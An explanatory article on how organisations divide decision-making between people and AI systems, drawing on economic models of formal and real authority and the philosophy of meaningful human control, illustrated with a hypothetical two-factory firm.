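# Human and automated decision-making in organisations: who keeps control of strategy

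## How organisations decide and where people stand in the process

In organisations such as companies, ministries and universities, some people propose decisions, some approve them and others carry them out. Since the early 2020s, many organisations have given part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to instructions. These systems draw up agendas, condense reports, draft plans and write minutes. Some work as AI agents, which use tools and carry out several steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. A person or a board usually keeps the right to approve decisions, but how much control over the organisation's direction this right gives them depends a good deal on what happens before and after the approval.

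### The steps of a decision

A decision of any size passes through six steps. Someone sets the agenda by choosing which questions the organisation takes up and in what order. Someone gathers information, and someone drafts the options. A person or body with the right to decide approves one of them, someone records the outcome, and staff carry it out. In practice the steps overlap, as when a board sends an options paper back for better figures.

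A hypothetical manufacturer with two factories must decide whether to close, keep or convert one of them. Its AI system prepares the agenda, the options paper and the minutes. Its board of directors votes, and its managers carry out the decision.

Economists had a reason for dividing decision-making among different people long before AI systems took over any of it. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split the decision process into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", since the same people usually do both, and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

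Fama and Jensen were concerned that managers of a large company bear little of the gain or loss from their own proposals. Most of it falls on the residual claimants, who are entitled to whatever remains after the organisation has met its fixed promises. In a company, these are the shareholders. A manager who could both propose and approve a decision might spend the shareholders' money for his own ends. Fama and Jensen use "separation" to mean that no individual holds exclusive rights of management and control over the same decision.

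Small firms often let the same people propose and approve decisions. This is efficient when one or two people hold the detailed knowledge a decision needs and that knowledge is hard to pass on. The safeguard is that they own the firm and bear the losses themselves. In a large organisation, the knowledge is scattered among many employees, so whoever knows the matter makes the proposal, and superiors ratify and monitor it. A board at the top has the power to hire, dismiss and pay the senior managers. Fama and Jensen point out that large companies, big professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all separate proposing from approving, so the separation presumably helps them survive. Their survival does not show how good their boards' decisions are.

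In the two-factory firm, the AI system does most of the initiation and the board ratifies, so the separation formally holds. But the system also writes the minutes, which directors use for monitoring, for example to check a year later whether a conversion has delivered what was promised. Fama and Jensen mention an auditing rule that whoever bills customers should have no part in recording their payments. A system that drafts the proposal and then records the board's response comes close to breaking that rule. The analogy is imperfect because the rule guards against people who profit from a false record, and an AI system has no salary or career at stake. But the system may still make the same mistake in both documents, and then directors will not be able to detect the proposal's error from the minutes.

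The board also depends on its managers for information, and AI may affect this even when it drafts nothing for the directors. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who can consult an AI system privately and at almost no cost. In the model, asking the board for help suggests that the chief executive lacks ability, which raises the risk of dismissal. A chief executive who can consult AI therefore asks the board less often. Shareholders respond by choosing a less independent board, which is slower to dismiss the chief executive, to restore the flow of information. Giving the directors their own AI weakens the effect, but reverses it only if the technology improves their abilities much more than the chief executive's. Ferreira and Li derive these results mathematically from assumptions about motives and do not test them on actual boards.

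### What makes a choice strategic

Much of what reaches a board has little to do with strategy. Van den Steen (2013), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". (The later journal version has "guide (or force)".) He arrives at this definition by asking what people mean when they complain that an organisation has no strategy. Usually they mean that its actions made sense individually but not together.

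His model puts this into a formula. Several people each make one choice in a common project, and each knows only about his or her own part of it. The project's revenue is

Π = Σ αₖIₖ + Σ γₖₗIₖₗ

where Iₖ is 1 if choice k is right taken by itself and 0 otherwise, and αₖ is what being right is worth. Iₖₗ is 1 if choices k and l fit each other, and γₖₗ is what the fit is worth. Left to themselves, the participants do fairly well on the first sum and leave the second to luck. A strategist who looks into a few of the choices and announces them gives everyone else something to fit their own choices to.

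Market position is a choice of this kind. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) gives the example of a luxury position, which may call for high-quality production in small batches. The position also affects prices and the skills the firm hires for, whereas the choice of an office supplier affects almost nothing else. Suppose that the right choice is worth 10 in either case, that production, pricing and hiring each gain another 10 by fitting the market position, and that no other decision gains by fitting the supplier. Managers who have to guess the market position put 30 at risk, while those who don't know the supplier lose nothing. The supply contract might be worth far more than 10 and still guide no other choice, so the amount of money at stake is a poor test of whether a decision is strategic.

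Irreversibility is also a poor test of whether a decision is strategic. Van den Steen shows that it makes having a strategy more valuable but does not make the irreversible decision itself part of the strategy. In his example, the American brewer Coors had to decide around 1985 whether to build a large brewery on the East Coast. Building it would be irreversible, but it made sense only if Coors meant to sell nationally. The strategic choice was therefore the geographic scope of the business, and the decision about the brewery should have followed from it.

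The two-factory decision is similar. Closing a factory is hard to undo, but whether to close, keep or convert it depends on what the firm means to sell and to whom. An options paper that assumes the present product range settles that strategic question before the directors vote. The answer then guides further choices, including which employees the firm retrains, moves or dismisses.

Strategic choices can also be very few. In one of Van den Steen's examples, a project consists of 1,000 choices that all interact equally, and the strategist investigates six or seven at most, even when investigating costs nothing. Broad declarations such as "maximise shareholder value" are not strategic choices, because everyone already expects them and so they guide nobody. Staff can learn a great deal, however, from a decision to stay out of an attractive market. A person or system that shapes only a few choices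 may therefore shape most of what the organisation does, if those choices are the right ones.

### In the loop, on the loop and full automation

Discussions of AI in organisations commonly describe people's role by where they stand in relation to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. When decisions are fully automated, no one approves or monitors them individually, although people may have written the rules beforehand and may audit the results in bulk.

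One firm can use all of these arrangements. When the board votes on the factory, it is in the loop. If software reorders parts while a buyer watches the orders and can cancel them, the buyer is on the loop. If software also sets the price of each spare part and nobody checks individual prices, the firm has fully automated that decision. Experimental AI-run shops extend full automation to a whole small business.

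The terms describe who can stop a decision but not who shaped it, which requires a finer scale. An early scale, by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, had ten levels. At the lowest, the computer gives no help. At higher levels, it narrows the alternatives to a few, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Towards the top, it acts first and informs the person afterwards or not at all. A single scale is limited because it gives one number to a whole task.

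Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assigned levels of automation separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A system can therefore be highly automated at one stage and much less so at the next. They added that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly insist that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution are different things for AI agents.

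Applied to the six steps in the two-factory firm, the approach gives the following picture.

| Step | What the AI system does | What people can do | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Ranks the matters for the meeting | The chair can add or strike items | High |
| Gathering information | Collects and condenses costs, orders and staff figures | Directors can ask for the originals | High |
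| Drafting options | Writes the paper on closing, keeping or converting | Directors can ask for another option | High |
| Approving | Nothing | The board votes | None |
| Recording | Writes the minutes | The board can correct them | High |
| Carrying out | Nothing | Managers act on the vote | None |

Humans make the decisions in this firm, but the directors choose among three options they did not draft, using figures they did not select. They have formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but may not have real authority, meaning effective control over what the firm decides. The third column lists what people can do, but they may not do it, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it.

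Real firms seem to be building arrangements like this. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (2026), a review of 62 works that has not been peer-reviewed, describes algorithms that filter options, rank priorities and strongly shape the final decision. It would classify the two-factory firm as a "sequential hybrid", in which the AI system's output goes to people who then decide. It distinguishes this from structures in which humans dominate throughout and from those that aggregate human and AI judgements.

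### How far firms have gone

A large international survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ferreira and Li, found that AI adoption among top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025, and that chief executives use AI more often than other executives do. This growth rate doesn't show how many executives use AI, since a rise from 10% to 16% would fit it as well as a rise from 50% to 80%. The most common uses among businesses in the survey were data processing with machine learning and text generation with language models, both of which belong more naturally to preparing decisions than to making them.

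*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), provides the survey evidence most relevant to who decides. The survey covered 2,102 executives in 21 industries and 116 countries (BCG, 2025). According to BCG's *When AI Becomes a Colleague* (2025), 35% of companies had begun to use agentic AI and another 44% planned to do so soon, but nearly half said they had no strategy for it. Among the most advanced adopters, 54% were pursuing scenarios in which AI both makes decisions and implements them.

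That last figure needs careful reading because it covers only the most advanced adopters, and "pursuing scenarios" can mean anything from a plan to a working system. The figure also does not separate a decision to refund a customer from a decision to close a factory. The funding of Ransbotham and colleagues' report is another reason for caution. Its imprint describes research done "in collaboration with and sponsored by" a partner. BCG is the partner that published the report jointly, and at least two of the five authors are BCG managing directors, one of whom co-leads its AI business in North America.

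Ferreira and Li cite the 54% as a sign that the practice is still limited. In April 2026, they judged that firms rarely had AI agents analyse complex business decisions independently, and found agents working on narrower tasks such as insurance claims, inventory and financial trading. The executives in the survey expected this to change. Those at the most advanced adopters were two to three times more likely to expect AI systems with decision-making authority in three years' time than to report having them in 2025.

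## What makes human control meaningful

A board can vote on every proposal and still have little effect on what the firm does, so the right to approve is a weak test of control. The best-known attempt at a stronger test is meaningful human control. Campaigners coined the phrase for weapons, two philosophers developed a theory of it, and other researchers have since applied it to cars, hiring software and, very recently, management.

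### From weapons to a theory of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a briefing by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy. The UK government had just promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and as legal if the system weighed the laws of war properly. Article 36 objected that requiring "human control" alone rules out almost nothing, because a person sets some of the mission's parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon.

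Article 36 listed what control over an attack requires. The operator and planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the system suggested a particular target. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must also answer for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

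These requirements applied to individual attacks, so approving a long mission with several attacks in it would not be enough. In 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noticed that people were already leaving out the reference to individual attacks, and urged them to state exactly what was under control. The same ambiguity arises in a firm, where directors may control an AI system in the sense that they can cancel the contract for it, without controlling any particular decision it prepares.

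*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a theory of "meaningful" control, which had been missing, and based it on the philosophy of free will. Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who knows he ought to help someone in the street but cannot make himself go out fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and adapts both requirements to the people and the system together.

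Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the relevant human moral reasons, however many layers of software or machinery separate a person from the final effects. Whether a system responds to those reasons depends on what it would do if they were different, just as a thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury would stand higher in a warmer room. Good results are not enough to establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

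The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary for control, and do not claim that control makes a decision good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage, has meaningful control of it and is guilty of the result. Their theory concerns moral reasons, whereas many of a firm's reasons are commercial. Applying it to organisations means widening "moral reasons" to cover any reasons that people in the organisation must answer for, which seems a fair extension.

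### Properties that designers can check

Engineers found the two conditions hard to apply when building systems. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposed four properties that a design team could check.

- People define explicitly where the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within those limits. A firm might let its AI system compare the costs of two factories but forbid it to recommend individual dismissals.
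- People and the system work from compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. In hiring, for instance, "competence" has to mean the same thing to the applicant, the employer and the software.
- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should carry more responsibility than authority, or hold more authority than ability.
- Explicit links connect the system's actions to human decisions in both directions. Whoever makes a decision knows at the time that they are responsible for what the system does with it, and anyone examining an outcome can find the human decisions behind it.

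The last property is stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires a log of human decisions, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. They derived all four properties by reasoning together from tracking and tracing, and illustrated them with hypothetical scenarios, so the properties are design proposals that still need testing. In one scenario, which resembles decision-making in a boardroom, software scores applicants' video interviews without explaining its scores, and a manager with the final say signs off the recommendations. The manager has authority but lacks the ability to use it because they take no real part in the assessment.

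### Four cases

Suppose a director of the two-factory firm receives the options paper and approves its recommendation in ten seconds. He has taken a positive action and will answer for the outcome, but he has not absorbed the information that Article 36 requires. His approval also fails on tracking, because he would have approved closing the other factory if the paper had recommended it, whether or not he cared about keeping its skilled workforce. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without forming a judgement of one's own. His vote adds no reasons of his own to the decision, although other people's reasons may still affect the outcome, for example if managers gave the system careful instructions.

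Tracing is less clear-cut here. If the director had the paper for a week, he could have understood it, and he is responsible because he chose not to read it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the similar example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the accident but is responsible because he chose to drink. If the paper reached the director a minute before the vote, more of the responsibility lies with whoever sent it so late. The ten seconds are weak evidence by themselves, since a director who had argued over three earlier drafts could sensibly approve the final one at a glance.

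The firm also has a system that orders spare parts automatically. The purchasing staff wrote its rules: reorder when stock falls below four weeks' sales, and stop if an order would exceed a set value. Nobody looks at individual orders, but the system still meets both conditions for meaningful human control. The staff want parts available without tying up too much cash, and the orders follow those reasons, since they rise and fall with sales and the staff can rewrite the rules when their priorities change. The staff also know what the system can do and that they will have to answer for a shortage.

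The conditions for meaningful human control would no longer hold if circumstances changed in ways the rules did not cover. If the firm decided to drop a product, the ordering system would keep buying parts for it, because the system relies on past sales, which are only a sign of future need. The staff therefore need a rule that excludes discontinued products, which is the kind of explicit limit that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have in mind.

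The chief executive uses an AI draft of the firm's strategy and can defend every choice in it. She can control the strategy without having written it. If she can explain why the firm should convert the second factory, what would have changed her mind and where the system tends to go wrong, then the strategy depends on her reasons and she also satisfies the tracing condition. However, a capable executive can find reasons for almost any competent draft, including one she would have rejected if she had started from a blank page. Her defence is better evidence of control if she can point to choices she changed, or name the facts that would make her reverse the ones she kept.

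She may also have trouble seeing what the draft leaves out. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people can appear to make a real choice after an AI system has already framed one future as realistic or responsible. The paper is mostly about individuals' life choices, but it also covers organisations that a system guides towards a strategy. Its argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. If Ji is right, the chief executive should also be able to defend what the draft omits, such as the option of selling the business.

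Suppose the drafting system runs on an outside supplier's model, and the supplier replaces that model overnight. The new model may respond to the firm's reasons better than the old one did, but nobody in the firm can show this before testing it. Tracing fails more clearly, because no single person understands both the new model and the firm's use of it. The staff understand only the old model. The supplier's engineers understand the new one, but they don't know what the firm uses it for and don't expect to answer for a factory closure.

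Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will allow him to do what he ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. By analogy, the managers who bought the drafting system should have secured advance notice of changes and time to test them. If they did not, some of the responsibility for a later mistake traces back to the contract. The ordering system avoids this problem because only the staff who understand its rules change them.

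### When automation passes and the approver fails

In these cases, the ordering system is under meaningful human control even though it acts without anyone's approval, while the director's approval adds no such control. This awkward result is possible because the theory defines control by reasons and understanding, and closeness to the action does not count in itself.

Scholars also disagree about how closely a person must control an autonomous weapon. Asaro and O'Connell hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedure before they deploy a weapon, even if nobody intervenes at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller can be distant in time and space, but doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand such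 weapons well enough.

The ordering system does not, however, meet Article 36's requirements, because no human action starts each order. One could combine the two approaches by requiring both a system that satisfies the theory and a positive human act for every order. In a business that places thousands of small orders, this would put a buyer in the position of the ten-second director many times a day. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that adding a person does not guarantee effective control, particularly over systems that operate at a speed and scale far beyond human capacities.

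The result offers much less support for automating strategy. The ordering system passes because its task is narrow and staff can state their reasons in advance as rules. It is hard to see how anyone could write such rules for deciding whether to close a factory, since directors may discover what matters to them only by arguing about it. Strategic choices are also few enough for a board to consider each one properly.

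In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) recommend setting AI's authority according to risk. AI may decide routine, low-risk matters alone and propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, but it should only support human decisions when the risk is high. They add that the human's choice must actually shape the outcome. Without that condition, the ten-second director would satisfy their scheme, because he does make the final decision.

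### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that it does not specify whose reasons these are. Suppose the AI system that prepares the factory decision responds perfectly to the owners' wish for a higher return. The managers may want to protect a plan they announced last year, and the staff may want to keep their jobs. Critics can object that such a system might count as under human control while it ignores most of the people it affects.

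Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that relevance is a moral question that people have to settle for each setting. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society has set through public authorities, and perhaps some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's peculiar reading of them. Two people can therefore accept the tracking condition but disagree about whether a system meets it. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the owners, managers and staff still have to settle which reasons are relevant.

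A more practical answer is to name the controllers beforehand. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which a system responds to the reasons of its designated controllers. In a company, the board is the obvious candidate. The staff's reasons would then count only to the extent that the board adopts them or a rule gives staff representatives a role, so the disagreement shifts to who designates the controllers.

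*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that an engineer who wrote the software or a policymaker who regulated its use can also count as a controller without acting on the system directly, as long as the system reliably follows their reasons. On this view, the person who wrote the factory system's instructions shares control with the directors and is partly responsible for the result.

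In *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) tried to make tracking usable in the design of cars that switch between human and automated driving. They put reasons on a scale from values through norms and plans to intentions. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* explains that an intention, such as handing a decision back to a person, is usually simpler and closer in time to what the robot does than a plan to rescue all the victims. In the factory decision, a manager's intention to cut overtime this month would be close to the system's output, while the value staff place on secure work would be far from it. The scale helps a designer notice the distant reasons but gives no rule for weighing them against the closer ones.

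The word "reason" is also ambiguous. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, the states of mind that move people, from normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. A manager's wish to impress investors is a motivating reason to close a factory, while the factory's losses, if they are real, are a normative reason. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, and that designing a system to track the wrong kind is morally problematic. This counts against training the factory system simply on what its managers want.

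It also creates a difficulty for the theory. If the loss of 200 jobs is a reason against closure for everyone equally, a system that responds to it responds to everybody's reasons, so tracking cannot help to identify who is responsible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* concludes that the theory can help assign responsibility only if some reasons belong to some people and not to others, which many versions of consequentialism deny. This may be less of a problem in organisations, where such reasons are common. For example, a union representative has a duty to defend members' jobs that the finance director does not share.

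One of the propositions accompanying *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) is that designers need mechanisms to identify the relevant human agents. A firm can at least start with its organisation chart, although the chart will not list everyone affected by a closure.

### Too little responsibility, or too much blame

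The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. With an ordinary machine, the maker is usually responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could predict or prevent, and then it seems unfair to hold either responsible. Veluwenkamp defines such gaps more broadly as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

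Meaningful human control can be missing even when all the necessary knowledge exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions about its use. The commanders accept that this is their job, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Although nobody intends to misuse it, no one person both understands its limits and expects to answer for the consequences. The same can easily happen in a firm, with the software team in the programmers' position and the directors in the commanders'. Telling the directors more firmly that they are accountable would not help, because they lack knowledge of the system.

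Pressure to find a culprit may put the blame for an automated system's failure on a person who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system and its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

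The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, nor authority exceed ability, helps to distinguish people who are blamed unfairly from those who deserve it. An analyst who must clear 300 AI recommendations a day, and whose manager complains about every delay, has formal authority to reject them but little time to find out which ones to reject. If a bad recommendation gets through and the firm blames the analyst, it has used the analyst as a moral crumple zone. The director who left the options paper unread for a week had both the time and the power to object, so his colleagues can fairly hold him to account.

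### Attempts to bring the concept into management

Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, apply the idea of meaningful human control to management. They coded 388 academic, military and institutional documents and concluded that AI speeds up decisions while moving people from deliberating to validating machine-generated options. In their model, meaningful human control preserves human scrutiny, the power to override and accountability under these conditions. It accounted for 7.4% of the coded themes, compared with 18.4% for the acceleration of decisions, though they caution that frequency does not prove importance.

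The shift from deliberation to validation fits the two-factory firm's board, but the evidence for it comes largely from war. Galetta and colleagues used search terms that paired AI with military decision-making, and they drew their conclusions about firms by analogy. A commander under fire may have seconds to decide, whereas a board can usually put off a decision to close a factory until its next meeting. If the directors merely validate the options before them, lack of time is probably not the main cause.

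Their version is also less demanding than the theory it borrows from. A firm could give its directors a review period, a right of override and clear accountability, and still have an AI system whose proposals would stay the same whatever the directors cared about. To test tracking, the firm would have to change a priority, such as the weight it gives to keeping skilled staff, and see whether the options paper changes too. Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control, even in the fields that have used the term longest, so a company that claims to have it should explain which of these tests it has passed.

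## Formal authority and real authority

A director who approves whatever the options paper recommends still has formal authority, which is the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) set out the standard economic model of how much real authority, or actual control, that right gives its holder. In the model, the gap between the two depends on who knows what. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's board. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

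The model involves a person who proposes and a person who can refuse. An AI system can take either side, with different results.

### Who is informed

Aghion and Tirole imagine a superior who holds formal authority and a subordinate who looks for projects to propose. At first all the projects look alike, and each side knows that at least one of them would be very bad for it. Both then investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing at all. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

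An informed holder picks the project she prefers, which is worth B to her, whatever the proposer recommends. An uninformed holder doesn't dare to choose for herself, because she might hit on a disastrous project. If the proposer is informed, she accepts his recommendation. The proposer's real authority is the probability that this happens:

(1 − E)e

He recommends his own favourite, which may be good for his career or less work to carry out. In the simplest version of the model, his favourite is also hers with probability α, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. So α measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort, the holder can expect

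EB + (1 − E)eαB

where EB comes from the cases she decides herself and the rest from the proposals she accepts. If neither side is informed, nothing happens and she gets zero.

Accepting a proposal blindly is therefore sensible in this model, since any chance that it suits her is better than doing nothing. A director who approves a paper in ten seconds may be acting rationally and still have no control over the decision.

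The weakness of the person with formal authority depends partly on the assumption that informed proposals never harm her. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some proposals could lose her money, she can withhold approval until the proposer shows her verifiable evidence that this one would not. For example, a board with no time to study two factories can still refuse to vote until it sees proof that closing one would not breach a supply contract.

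### The two-factory firm before and after AI

Suppose the firm's planning staff used to write its options papers, and the board faces many decisions like the one about the factories. Let B = 1 and α = 0.8. The directors knew enough to choose for themselves in 60% of cases (E = 0.6), and the staff were informed in half of all cases (e = 0.5). The staff had real authority when they were informed and the directors were not, which was 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20% of cases. The board's payoff was 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76.

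The firm then gives the drafting to an AI system, which is informed in 95% of cases. The directors now receive a finished paper on everything and look into matters themselves much less often, so E falls to 0.2. All these numbers are illustrative.

| | Planning staff propose | AI system proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Board makes its own choice | 60% | 20% |
| Board accepts the proposal | 20% | 76% |
| Nobody knows enough to act | 20% | 4% |
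| Board's payoff | 0.76 | 0.808 |

The board is better off, although it controls a third as many decisions as before. It loses 0.4 from the choices it no longer makes and gains about 0.45 from the extra proposals it accepts.

This small gain disappears if α is too low. If α is the same for the staff and the AI system, the two arrangements are equally good when 0.6 + 0.2α = 0.2 + 0.76α, or α ≈ 0.71. Below that, the board would do better with its planning staff. But α need not be the same for both. If it stays at 0.8 for the staff, the AI system needs an α of about 0.74 to match them.

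The gain also depends on how much harm mistakes do. If an unsuitable proposal, such as closing the wrong factory, gives the board −1 instead of 0, the payoff is 0.72 with the staff and 0.656 with the AI system, even at α = 0.8.

### Why the board investigates less

Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason for the fall in E. The holder's benefit from becoming informed is (1 − αe)B, because she gains her own best project but gives up the proposal she would otherwise have accepted. This benefit was 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 with the planning staff and is 0.24 with the AI system. Directors who weigh their effort against its benefit will therefore investigate less as the proposer improves, although how much less depends on how burdensome they find the effort.

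Reducing E still lowers their payoff by 0.096. If they had kept it at 0.6 after the AI system arrived, their payoff would have been 0.904, and the system would have decided 38% of cases instead of 76%. The reduction makes sense only if the time it saves is worth more than the lost payoff.

A board may also investigate too little because its members share the benefit of investigating. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors split the returns, each has a reason to leave the investigation to the others, although having more people who might become informed can outweigh this. Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the proposer, because a superior with too many matters to oversee learns less about each, and one with less time to decide investigates less thoroughly. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have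 to rubber-stamp it. An AI system that sends the board more papers at shorter notice could gain real authority without making better proposals.

Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in an ill-informed superior. The more the superior knows, the more often she overrules the proposer, and the less effort he puts into investigating. His benefit from investigating is (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that she is informed and b is his private benefit from getting his own project. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give its superiors somewhat too much to oversee, because subordinates can then trust them not to interfere.

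### An AI system on the holder's side

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an AI that works for the principal, the person who assigns authority. The AI finds her preferred project with probability E at no extra cost. A human employee, who has his own preferences, also investigates, at his own cost. The principal decides in advance whether the AI or the employee will make the final choice.

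In one of their examples, a long-haul lorry driver might want to detour through a friend's town for lunch, which the AI would never do, but he may cope better than the AI with unusual roadworks. Similarly, a hiring manager may discriminate, but may also notice things about an applicant that are not on the CV.

If the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI fails, so he gains (1 − E)b from being informed. If he has the final say, he gains (1 − Eβ)b, where β is the share of his private benefit he would get from the AI's choice anyway. Since β is at most 1, he works at least as hard when he has the final say as when the AI does. Either way, he works less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues call the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

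A better AI can therefore leave the principal worse off. In their simplest numerical version, with the AI in charge and B = 1, the employee becomes informed with probability 1 − E, and the principal's payoff is

E + (1 − E)²α

At α = 0.8, the principal gets 0.8 without AI. Her payoff falls to about 0.69 when E is 0.375 and returns to 0.8 only when E reaches 0.75, so an AI that finds the answer in fewer than three-quarters of cases leaves her worse off than having none. This version favours the firm without AI, because its employee always finds the answer, but an AI can also leave the principal worse off in other versions whenever human effort falls steeply enough as the AI improves.

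When E is at least as high as α, the principal should put the AI in charge no matter how hard the employee would otherwise work, because his preferences are too far from hers. In other cases, she may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows, so that the employee stays alert. She may even want what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards choices the employee dislikes, so that he works hard to pre-empt it.

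These results suggest that planning staff at the two-factory firm might put less work into their proposals if the directors bought an AI system to check them. The results are mathematical, however, and depend on the assumption that one side's knowledge makes the other's redundant.

*Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the employee finds ideas and the manager finds out what each idea is worth to both of them. She can then reject ideas that would have hurt him too, which gives him more reason to look for good ones. The paper's example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. His designers often described his interventions as motivating. Orzach and Quist find that intervention can motivate employees when their interests are close to the manager's and further information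 is valuable. So an AI system that helps directors find flaws in a staff proposal may encourage the staff, while one that supplies a rival proposal is more likely to discourage them.

### When a strategist needs formal control

Gans, one of the three economists who modelled the sleepy employee, later asked in *AI as Strategist* what would happen if an AI were the strategist. The paper adapts Van den Steen's theory, in which a strategist settles a few choices so that others can fit their own choices to those. A strategist with formal control over a decision imposes a choice, but one without it can only announce a view. The manager in charge follows that view with probability ρ, which measures the strategist's credibility, and otherwise relies on his own judgement.

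Suppose the strategist is right 90% of the time and the manager 70%. With formal control, the firm makes the right choice 90% of the time. If the strategist can only make announcements, the firm chooses correctly 80% of the time when managers follow half of them (ρ = 0.5) and 88% when they follow nine in ten (ρ = 0.9). Formal control therefore adds ten percentage points when the strategist has moderate credibility, but only two when credibility is high. It may also help decisions fit together, but this benefit shrinks in the same way as ρ rises.

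Gans compares improving a supply chain with entering a new market. He supposes that managers would follow an AI strategist on the supply chain 85% of the time and a human one 70%. On market entry, they would follow the AI 40% of the time and the human 80%. If c is the value of better coordination and v the value of getting the decision right, formal control over market entry is worth an extra 0.6c + 0.46v to the AI and 0.2c + 0.32v to the human. (The paper prints 0.16v for the human, but its own inputs give 0.32v.) Formal control over the supply chain is worth an extra 0.15c + 0.22v to the AI and 0.3c + 0.19v to the human, so the human gains more from it than the AI does only if c is greater than a fifth of v.

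Gans concludes that an AI strategist may need the least formal control where its analysis is strongest, because managers can see that it works and follow it voluntarily. Formal control matters most when the AI knows enough to be useful but has not yet convinced managers. In a later revision of the paper, a transparent AI can guide managers by influence, while an opaque one needs formal control before the firm can benefit from its expertise.

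These conclusions depend on Gans's assumption that AI excels where data are plentiful and that people do better where decisions call for judgement and intuition. He calls this a caricature and admits that it extrapolates from stereotypes about machines and people. His plain-language version from winter 2026 keeps the assumption and adds that people can persuade through stories and empathy, while AI has to rely on logical arguments grounded in data.

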